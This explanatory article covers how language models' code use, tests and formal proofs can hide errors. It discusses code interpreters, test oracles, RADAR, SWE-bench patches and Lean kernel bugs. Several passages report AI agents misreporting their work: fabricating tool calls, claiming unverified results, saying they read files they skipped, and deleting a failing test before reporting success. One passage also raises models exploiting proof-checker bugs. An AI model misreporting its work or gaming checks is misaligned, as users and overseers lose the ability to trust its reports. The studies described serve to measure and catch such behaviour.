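The abstract puts the loss more strongly, with models without tools winning "up to 41.5% more often". This figure is a ratio for one model, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge preferred its text solutions 58.6% of the time and its solutions with the interpreter 41.4% of the time, a difference of 17.2 percentage points. Dividing 58.6 by 41.4 gives 1.415, hence "41.5% more often".

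It is also odd that GPT-4.1-mini shows harm from running code, because it ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. Even if the text version won every comparison where the model ran code and half of the rest, it would win 0.836 × 50% + 16.4% = 58.2% of the comparisons, slightly less than it actually won. So something else probably contributed. Having an interpreter available might change how a model writes, even when it doesn't run code, or part of the gap might be luck, since the model solved only about 300 of the 1,000 problems. It may also have run code more often on the problems it got right.

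Claude Opus 4, by contrast, ran code on almost every problem. It and o4-mini were the only models whose interpreter versions did better in the judge's comparison, and they also had by far the largest gains in accuracy, 12.5 and 19.3 points. By this judge's assessment, the models whose accuracy improved most did not reason worse with the interpreter.

### Which errors became more common

GPT-5 also labelled the errors in solutions to problems that a model had answered correctly both with and without the interpreter. Logical leaps were more common with the interpreter for all seven models, and unsupported assumptions were more common for six. This is the study's most consistent evidence that models can use code in place of an argument.

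Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also report that algebra and arithmetic errors became rarer and strategy errors more common. In their figures, however, algebra and arithmetic errors fell for only four models and rose slightly for three, while strategy errors rose for four and fell for three. For Claude Opus 4, strategy errors fell by 9.0 points and algebra errors by 10.3. These drops may explain why the judge preferred its solutions with code even though they contained more unsupported assumptions.

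For most models, the judge was also more likely to prefer the text solution on problems where the model had called the interpreter many times. The length and complexity of the code made no clear difference. Making many calls could cause weak reasoning, or it could be a sign that the model didn't know how to approach the problem.

### How much the measures can show

Most of these results depend on GPT-5's judgment. It was told to break ties by choosing the solution with clearer reasoning, which probably favours a written derivation over a computation.

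The reference solutions also favour derivations. A program can solve a problem with only a few hundred possible cases by checking them all, but that solution loses marks for each step of the reference argument it didn't need. Even solutions written without code left out nearly half of the reference steps, so many of the "missing" steps may belong to a different approach. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

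Step accuracy is harder to interpret. The process reward model rated GPT-4.1-mini's text solutions best, at 93.0%, and GPT-5's worst, at 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite other work showing that such models are unreliable at judging long, complex reasoning.

People then read 70 of the solutions and found Tool-Induced Myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). The researchers had first picked out solutions with correct answers that the judge rated below the text version and in which the process reward model had flagged an error. From these they took the ten with the most missing steps for each model. Because they chose the most suspicious solutions, the figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is in ordinary use, and even in this sample 32 solutions didn't have it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues dropped the figure from the abstract of the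 version published at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology.

### What the missing arguments look like

The individual solutions are better evidence than the averages. One problem involves a "lame king", a chess piece that can move to any adjacent square outside its current column. It starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 board and may not visit a square twice. The task is to find the most squares it can visit.

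o4-mini gave the right answer, 43. For the claim that no path is longer, it referred to a counting argument that it never gave. The argument is short. Every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. The three even columns contain 21 squares, and an alternating path can visit at most one more odd square than even squares, so it can visit at most 22 + 21 = 43.

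The answer also requires that a path of 43 squares exists. A computer search is enough to justify this if the model prints the whole path, because a reader can then check each move. o4-mini mentioned a computer search and a hand-drawn zigzag as ways to find a path, but the solution in the paper lists only parts of a path.

Another problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. For example, the numbers 1 to 6 work because 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers, for each starting number up to a limit. It found the sets that start at 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that this "strongly suggests" there are no others. Its final answer listed the three sets without that reservation.

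A little algebra would have turned the same search into a proof. If the set starts at n, the two products that are added together come to at least

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2

and the third product is at most

(n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20

The first expression is larger whenever n is greater than 6, so only six starting numbers are left to check. Gemini's script had already found the sets that work.

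Claude Opus 4 relied on a pattern instead. It looked for a formula that would hold for every n, and treated a match at n = 2, 3 and 4 as support. The formula was right, but a pattern that holds for small n can fail for larger n. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32.

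### Asking for a derivation

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In the simpler one, they inserted a sentence after each problem, as if the model had written it, to the effect that code results are only hints and the solution should come from mathematical reasoning. The judge then preferred the interpreter version 52.7% of the time, up from 45.6%. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, which eliminated most of the gain over the 24.6% the model scored without an interpreter.

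The other remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The better answers came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. For the worse ones, the researchers had the model rewrite passages to skip steps and rely on the code's output. After training, the judge preferred the interpreter version 58.2% of the time, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, a difference of six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

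This apparent improvement required extra training, and step accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. The instructions for writing the worse solutions also suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests". GPT-4.1 may have learned partly to avoid such phrases, which could make a solution look better to the judge without making its argument more complete.

### When a search is enough

A numerical search needs no further argument if it covers every case. Suppose the bakery wants the most profitable price for a loaf between $1 and $10, in whole cents. There are 901 possible prices. If the formula for profit is right, a program that tries them all will show which price is most profitable.

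A search can also be enough if the user needs only an approximate answer and the possible error has a known limit. For x² + 16/x, values of x below 1 make 16/x greater than 16, and values above 4 make x² greater than 16, so the minimum must lie between 1 and 4. In that range, the curve's slope never exceeds 14 in size. The program tried a value every 0.01, so every point in the range is within 0.005 of one it tried, and the true minimum can't be more than 14 × 0.005 = 0.07 below 12. That is close enough for someone cutting material to the nearest tenth.

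A numerical search can find that the minimum of x² + 16/x for positive x is 12, but that isn't enough for a student who has to explain why the minimum is exactly 12, or for an engineer who wants to know how it depends on the number 16. A derivation shows that the minimum of x² + c/x is 3(c/2)^(2/3) for any positive c, whereas the search has to be rerun for each c, sometimes over a wider range of x.

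Searching without a proof is also reasonable when a mistake would do little harm or would soon be noticed. The model should then describe the result as the smallest value it found and give the range it tried. It should not state that "the minimum is 12", because the search hasn't proved that, even if it is true.

### What the model reports having run

A user who sees only the finished answer depends on the model's description of its work, and the model can claim to have run a program that never ran. When Anthropic gave Claude models requests that needed a tool they didn't have, earlier models sometimes made up a tool call as though a command had run. Claude Mythos consistently told the user that the tool was missing.

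A false report can also end up in someone else's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example of misaligned behaviour in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol updated an internal research draft with the unsupported claim that an equation had been computed and verified. The claim would have given readers of the draft more reason to trust the equation than the work justified.

The largest recent test of such reports covers reading files rather than running code. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text and compared their final reports with logs of what they had done. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user. Roughly half of all runs therefore ended with a review that the user didn't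 know was incomplete. In those runs, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit by Claude Fable 5. The agent opened 41 of 100 files but told the user that it had read the full source code. It found none of the four planted defects. Three were in files it hadn't opened. The fourth was in a file it had opened, so even an accurate list of the files it had read wouldn't have revealed that defect.

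Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished work done and hiding errors. The study, done for the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Severe cases were those that were blatant or had serious consequences, so these figures leave out milder exaggerations. The other study gave agents large reviews in which it was tempting to skip files, and counted any report that hid the fact that files had been skipped.

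In one of the public sessions, an agent had to convert a set of software tests. It couldn't get one of them to work and deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its private reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that the tests had been converted, with a green tick. Running the remaining tests wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the failing test was gone.

A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If the bakery program used zero because the file of returned loaves was missing, a model could truthfully report that the program ran and printed 68 without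 telling the user about the missing file.

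## Tests and run-time checks when the right answer is unknown

A model can describe its work accurately and still report a wrong number, so users also need ways to check the number itself. Programmers usually test a program by running it on inputs whose correct output they know. A test oracle is anything they use to judge whether an output is right, such as an answer key, an older program that works, or a person who knows the subject.

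Someone who asks a model a new question often has none of these. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people write many programs to find answers they don't know, so they can't test those programs by checking the output against the right answer. She called such programs non-testable. The same difficulty affects research on code. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) sorts 86,726 faulty programs by cause, but includes only programs that crashed or didn't compile. It leaves out wrong outputs because judging them requires working out what each program was meant to do.

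Tests can miss bugs even with a perfect oracle. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

### Five partial checks

Suppose the bakery supplies three shops and wants to know how much it earned from them in March. One table lists the deliveries:

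| Delivery | Shop | Loaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hill | 40 |
| 2 | Hill | 20 |
| 3 | Mill | 30 |
| 4 | Quay | 50 |

Another table lists what each shop pays per loaf: $4 at Hill, $5 at Mill and $3 at Quay. The program joins the two tables, which means it matches each delivery with its shop's price. It then multiplies and adds:

```python
merged = deliveries.merge(prices, on="shop")
print((merged["loaves"] * merged["price"]).sum())
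```

The right total is $540. But if the price table still has Mill's old price of $4.50 as well as the new one, the join matches Mill's delivery with both prices, so the program counts those 30 loaves twice and prints 675.

The simplest check is to run the program on a special case with an obvious answer. One delivery of 10 loaves at $4 should give $40, and a program that added the price instead of multiplying by it would print 14. This check misses Mill's old price, because the tester's small table contains only one price.

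Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, doesn't need the right answer because it checks a relation that must hold between the outputs of several runs. For example, reordering the bakery's deliveries shouldn't change its earnings, and doubling every delivery should double them. The reordering test would catch a program that kept only the first delivery for each shop, because swapping Hill's two deliveries would change its total from $460 to $380. The program with Mill's old price passes both tests, since reordering doesn't change its total and doubling the deliveries raises it from $675 to $1,350.

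A range check tests whether an answer falls within rough limits. The shops took 140 loaves at $3 to $5 each, so the total must be between $420 and $700. If the prices were in cents, the program would print 54,000 and fail the check, but an answer of 675 would pass.

Counting rows before and after the join catches the old price, because four deliveries have become five rows. But two errors can cancel out: if someone has also typed "Hil" for the delivery of 20 loaves, the join drops that row, the count returns to four, and the program prints 595. Checking that every delivery appears exactly once is safer. The pandas `merge` function has an option that does part of this check by stopping the program if any shop has two prices.

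The last check is to calculate the total by a second method, such as adding up each shop's loaves and looking up its price in a Python dictionary. A dictionary holds only one price per shop, so this method gives $540 or $525, depending on which of Mill's prices it keeps. Both results differ from $675. But if Hill returned six unsold loaves for a refund, the bakery earned only $516, and two methods that rely on the delivery table will both give $540.

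The other four checks would miss the refund too, because it isn't in either table. Substituting an answer back into an equation has the same limitation, since it tests the answer only against the equation the program used.

### Checking each operation as it happens

A system that runs an agent's operations can make some of these checks automatically. *Fail Loudly* describes one such system, RADAR, and an audit that motivated it. The audit examined DS-STAR, an earlier data-analysis agent that already checks its own plans and results. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem.

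In one task, an agent without RADAR had to put two Top-5 rankings side by side. It merged the tables without specifying which rows to match, so the software paired every row in one with every row in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

With RADAR, the agent must request each step as one of eight typed operations, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query or submitting an answer. Each type of operation has a fixed form in which the agent names the input tables and other details. RADAR records what each operation returned, including column names and row counts, and compares later requests with these records before running them.

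The records showed that the two rankings were tables of five rows each, and the agent's query had no condition for pairing their rows. RADAR rejected the query before it ran and required either a pairing condition or confirmation that the agent wanted every combination. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

RADAR is more cautious when its evidence may be incomplete. Suppose a query selects the rows where the country is "United States", and a preview of the table shows only "USA" and "Canada". "United States" might appear further down, so the preview doesn't justify a rejection. For this kind of check, RADAR needs a complete list of the column's values. If d is the number of different values in the column, L is the list that RADAR has obtained, and τ is the most values it will list, the requirement is

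0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

The column must have at least one value but few enough to list, and the list must contain each distinct value exactly once. If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", a search for "United States" can't match anything, so RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the two values.

A suspicious result can be correct. For example, a query may return no rows because a shop had no deliveries. RADAR returns the empty result with details of the values and the join columns, and the agent decides whether to revise the query. This is an advantage over Necula's Eurostat experiment, where retries started only after a visible failure.

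### Why errors of scope remain

With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289 across the 1,054 tasks, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. The table shows the share of each system's delivered results that contained a silent error.

| Silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any kind | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, such as a faulty merge | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

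These percentages imply that transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, roughly 70% of the total improvement. Errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161 and make up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

A faulty merge often leaves evidence in the data, such as 25 rows where the inputs had five each, but a query with the wrong scope usually doesn't. Suppose a manager asks for sales in Europe and the agent selects only European Union countries, leaving out Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Every country name in the query exists, the query returns plenty of rows, and the total is correct for those countries. The query is wrong because it doesn't match what the manager meant. RADAR's designers deliberately left the interpretation of the question to the language model, so its checks have nothing to compare the query with.

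DS-STAR and RADAR differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. Switching off parts of RADAR gives a better measure. Without its checks, feedback and automatic repairs, the number of silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Without the module that gathers evidence from the files before the analysis, it rose to 409. Checks on operations therefore seem to work best when the agent has already looked closely at the data.

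The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it missed mistakes in those that earned partial credit. On DABStep, a set of questions about financial data, RADAR scored much higher than DS-STAR on the hard tasks (47.1% against 22.8%) but slightly lower on the easy ones (80.6% against 86.1%).

### When the model writes its own tests

Coding agents often write tests for their own programs. If a model has misread the task, as happened with some of the bug reports in Mehta's study, its tests may contain the same mistake as its code.

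*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this with the joint failures that Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs. Tests can also be too narrow even when the interpretation is right, because a model tends to test the cases it wrote the code for. A later change can then break other cases without failing a test.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code harms a model's tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three collections of Python tasks. They kept programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs, choosing the one whose fault was hardest to find for each task. The models then wrote tests either in the same conversation in which they had written the faulty program or in a new one where they saw only the task description.

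A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct reference program passed. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did better without the code. When a model saw both the description and the code, its tests detected only about two percentage points more of the faults than when it saw the code alone, which suggests that it mostly stopped using the description.

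Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't remove the gap, and neither did having more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when asked to verify its work, but they detected fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone. The tests ran more than 95% of the program's lines in most conditions, so the models weren't simply leaving parts of the code untested.

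The most likely problem was the expected output in each test. Tests written from the description often used inputs that exposed fewer faults than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected more faults. The tests written with the code in view more often triggered a wrong output but failed to flag it. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the expected outputs directly, so this explanation is an inference.

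*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example of a model writing a test that accepts a bug. The correct program compares two pieces of text character by character, while the faulty one uses a general equality check that can return "false" even when the characters match. The model wrote a test that expected "true" when given the correct program, but one that expected "false" when given the faulty program, treating the faulty behaviour as intended. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

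Writing the tests in a separate conversation is therefore an easy improvement, provided that the second conversation doesn't include the code or the first model's explanation of it. Even then, the tests in Konstantinou and colleagues' study missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen difficult faults, so tests would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary ones.

### How undetected mistakes build up

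In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when an agent relies on its own tests for a long time. They gave ten agents 280 series of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results.

The agents completed about 95% of the requests they received one at a time, but on average only 51% of the series ended with code that passed all the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 66.7%. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

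Earlier mistakes made later requests harder. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, and on 61.1% when three or more were. Some of that difference is because mistakes cluster around difficult requests. But when the agents started the requests that followed a mistake with the human developers' code instead of their own, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

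A second model was a poor substitute for the hidden tests. When the ten models reviewed finished code, they judged it correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most were too lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were too strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Telling the agent that verification had failed, without saying why, helped more. The researchers did this after each failed request and allowed one repair, which raised the average share of completed series from 51% to 59%. Starting again from the same code without the message didn't help, presumably because the agent had no reason to look for a mistake. A message that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of the message without that detail.

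### Wrong code that passes a project's tests

Tests written by a project's developers aren't based on the model's misreading, but they cover only some of the program's behaviour. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, the collection from which Mehta took 50. Claude's patches passed the hidden tests for 425 of them (85.0%). For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a new test that the patch would fail but the developers' own patch would pass. It succeeded for 134, leaving 291 (58.2% of the 500).

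Of the 425 patches that passed every hidden test, 134 (31.5%) behaved differently from the developers' patch on some input. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, not the percentage of passing patches.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) shows how such a patch passes the tests. One bug report in the collection, for the website-building library Django, concerns a function that converts special characters so that browsers display them safely. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, depends on the first one's output. The developers' tests check that output but never run the second function, so a patch that leaves the second function broken passes them all.

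Code that behaves differently from the developers' patch isn't always wrong, however. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a function that counts the elements in an object. The developers' description said the function should return 0 for anything that isn't an object, but their own code returned −1. All three models followed the description. The models' code had faults elsewhere and didn't compile, but an audit that treated the developers' code as correct would also have marked the 0 as wrong.

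*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that an earlier audit, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. By running all of the developers' available tests, the auditors found that 68 of the patches were wrong. They also compared the patches with the developers' own and found suspicious differences in 260, most of which the wider tests hadn't caught. They checked 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong, four right and 51 uncertain.

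If those 77 are typical, between 74 and 246 of the 260 suspicious patches are wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are wrong. That is 8% to 28% of all 877 patches. The comparison found many possible mistakes, but it still ran into the oracle problem, because often nobody could say what the right behaviour was.

"Verified" in the collection's name refers to a different check, for tests that unfairly reject correct patches. *RoboBugBench* (2026) explains that 93 people reviewed 1,699 tasks for this problem and kept 500. They didn't measure how often the tests accepted wrong patches. A later audit found that 77% of the 500 tasks had at least one wrong patch that passed. This figure counts tasks, so it doesn't mean that 77% of passing patches are wrong.

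### Reusing a tested routine

A model can avoid some of these problems by calling a routine that other people have already tested, instead of writing a new program. Because they tested it on cases with known answers, the routine can be reliable for a new case whose answer nobody knows.

Medicine is a good field for comparing the two approaches because doctors use many standard formulas to estimate risks and doses. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), Goodell and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 48 such calculations, and it got about a third wrong without help. In a further 10,000 trials, they gave models a search tool for retrieving relevant text, a code interpreter, or a set of purpose-built calculators.

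The calculators helped most, cutting the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for Llama-based models and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT models. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a review that discusses the study, concludes that validated tools should do the computing while language models choose the tools and explain the results.

A model with a code interpreter can run the arithmetic, but it still has to recall the formula, which a medical calculator would supply. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), GLM-4.6V answered 51.9% of 1,100 clinical questions correctly when it had to recall the formulas and 81.5% when the prompt included them. It had access to Python both times, so most of the gain probably came from having the right formulas.

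A routine written for a specific calculation may still be untested. MedCalc-Bench, the source of those questions, generates its answer key with its own programs for 55 clinical calculators. Krohn-Grimberghe compared these programs with the original medical sources and found about 20 errors. One program, which adds points for a patient's chronic diseases, had "diease" instead of "disease" in a field name. As a result, it gave patients with liver disease no points for that condition and printed a score that was too low, without reporting an error.

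A range check would probably miss this because the low score is still plausible. A metamorphic test would catch it, since adding liver disease to a patient's record should raise the score but doesn't here.

Models can also write calculators for later use. *AgentMD* describes an agent that produced 2,164 of them from medical papers. They were more than 85% accurate in quality checks, and more than 90% passed unit tests. At those rates, the collection could contain a few hundred faulty calculators. A fault in a shared calculator affects everyone who uses it, but each use is a chance to notice the fault, and one correction fixes it for everyone. Programs written for a single question usually lack these advantages.

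A correct calculator can still return a wrong score if the model enters the wrong values. After Krohn-Grimberghe supplied the formulas, many of the remaining errors came from taking the wrong values from a patient's notes. For example, if the notes cover two hospital stays and the model enters a blood test from the wrong one, the calculator will return a plausible score for the wrong date.

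## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Testing runs a program on some of its inputs. In formal verification, a proof shows that the program meets its specification on every input the specification allows. A separate program, the checker, verifies the proof. A language model can write the program, the specification and the proof.

### A short verified function

This method finds the bakery's largest delivery. It is in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification:

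```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, a condition on the input. It excludes empty lists because they have no largest number. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which describe the result: m is in the list, and no number in the list is larger. The precondition and postconditions together form the specification.

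Dafny can't follow every pass through the loop, because the list can have any length. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. Here the invariant is that m is in the list and is at least as large as the first i numbers. The proof has three steps:

1. Before the first pass, i is 1 and m is the first number, so the invariant holds.
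2. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because m takes the next number's value if that number is larger and otherwise stays the same.
3. The loop ends when i equals the length of the list. The first i numbers are then the whole list, so the postconditions hold.

The loop must also end, which it does because i grows by 1 on each pass. If the model had written `<` instead of `>` in the `if` line, the second step would fail and Dafny would report an error without running the method.

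Dafny turns these steps into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. Why3 works similarly, as does Verus, a tool for Rust programs. In Lean, which mathematicians use most, the author supplies a complete proof, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks each step.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

A proof is sound if every step is valid, even if a model found it by guesswork after a thousand failed attempts. The checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. The reader still has to trust the checker, the proof's assumptions and the statement it proves.

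Some assumptions are easy to find. Lean's `sorry` keyword stands in for a missing proof, and an author can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Anyone reviewing a Lean file should search for both. A precondition is also an assumption. If `Largest` required a list with fewer than zero items, every program would meet the specification, because no such list exists.

Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory checking it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

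### Flaws in the checkers

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the "disproof" used that gap to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. The "disproof" also passed nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but the version in use was a week old and had a different bug, which let the faulty expression through. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

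Two checkers with different bugs are unlikely to accept the same accidental mistake. But an author looking for a false proof can build one that exploits both bugs. Estimates of how often programs fail together on random inputs, like those for the missile interceptor programs, don't apply to that case.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticised Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel, and acknowledged that Isabelle has had such bugs too. Two days later, de Moura reported several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which an OpenAI model specialised in security had helped to find. Nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's objection, although the errors were found in a deliberate search for bugs, not in a proof that anyone had believed.

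A flaw outside the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as checked. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, and Lean's developers have patched it.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel that would let it accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so relying on it still requires some trust in that kernel. A compiler bug could also still make con-leche give a wrong verdict. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate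 con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

A model rewarded for proofs may learn to exploit such bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

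### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Even a perfect checker can't make up for a weak specification. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A useless program that always returns an empty list has a valid proof that it meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

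Adding conditions one at a time shows which one is missing. The input in this table is 40, 20, 20.

| The output must | A program can return |
| --- | --- |
| be in order | an empty list |
| be in order and have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| also contain exactly the values found in the input | 20, 40, 40 |
| be in order and contain each value as many times as the input does | 20, 20, 40 |

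The third program keeps one copy of each value and fills the remaining places with copies of the largest. Only the last specification forces the program to sort. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, describe the same solution in earlier work on sorting algorithms. The output must be ordered and must be a permutation of the input, which means that the two lists have the same multiset of values. A multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repeats. In Dafny, with a as the input and b as the output, the full specification is:

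```dafny
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Running the empty-list program once on any real list would have exposed the problem, so a few ordinary tests are worthwhile even for a program with a proof.

### How well models write verified code

Models do much better when people supply the specification. In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, which contains 12,504 formal specifications. Models had to write a program and a proof for each. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three sets contain different problems, so the percentages aren't a direct comparison of the languages, though Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean author has to write out.

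Another 2025 benchmark, *VERINA* by Ye, Yan and colleagues, also asked models to write the specification. It has 189 tasks in Lean. Given one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4%, a specification that allowed all correct results and no incorrect ones for 51.0%, and a valid proof for 3.6%.

Proof-writing has improved greatly since then, at least in mathematics. Axiom Math's system has solved 264 hard problems on Lean's leaderboard. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. These results are little evidence about whether models now write better specifications, because the statements to prove were known in advance.

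When the model writes everything, a successful verification can be hard to interpret. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, translated ten Python programs into WhyML, the language that Why3 verifies, and added specifications. The model had up to ten tries at each program and saw the error messages after each failure. Simple programs took 1.5 tries on average, programs with `for` loops took 4, and those with `while` loops took 5.5. The only outright failure the paper reports is bubble sort, a basic sorting method. About half the errors, such as calling a library that doesn't exist, came from poor knowledge of Why3.

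Some of the successful proofs establish less than they appear to. For a binary search, the model failed to carry over Python's decimal numbers and instead proved a version with whole numbers. For a program that adds up a list, it dropped the loop and proved a recursive function. Danial and Khan also found that when a postcondition was complex, the model resorted to the simplest specification available. Someone who runs the original Python therefore has a proof about a different program, and that proof may establish very little.

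Another approach is to verify what a model claims about existing code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that turns an agent's written explanation into formal claims, then uses a program to check whether the conclusion follows from them. The method confirmed the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 memory errors. On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, it caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgments.

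A complete check would need two implications:

code ⇒ claims
claims ⇒ conclusion

Sistla and colleagues tested only whether an agent's conclusion follows from its claims about a program, and left checking the claims themselves to future work. Suppose an agent claims that a variable is always 0 and concludes that the program never prints anything but 0. The check can confirm that the conclusion follows from the claim, even if the variable is actually 2.

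### Formal statements that miss the meaning

A formal statement can look right but differ from the intended one in a small detail. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof.

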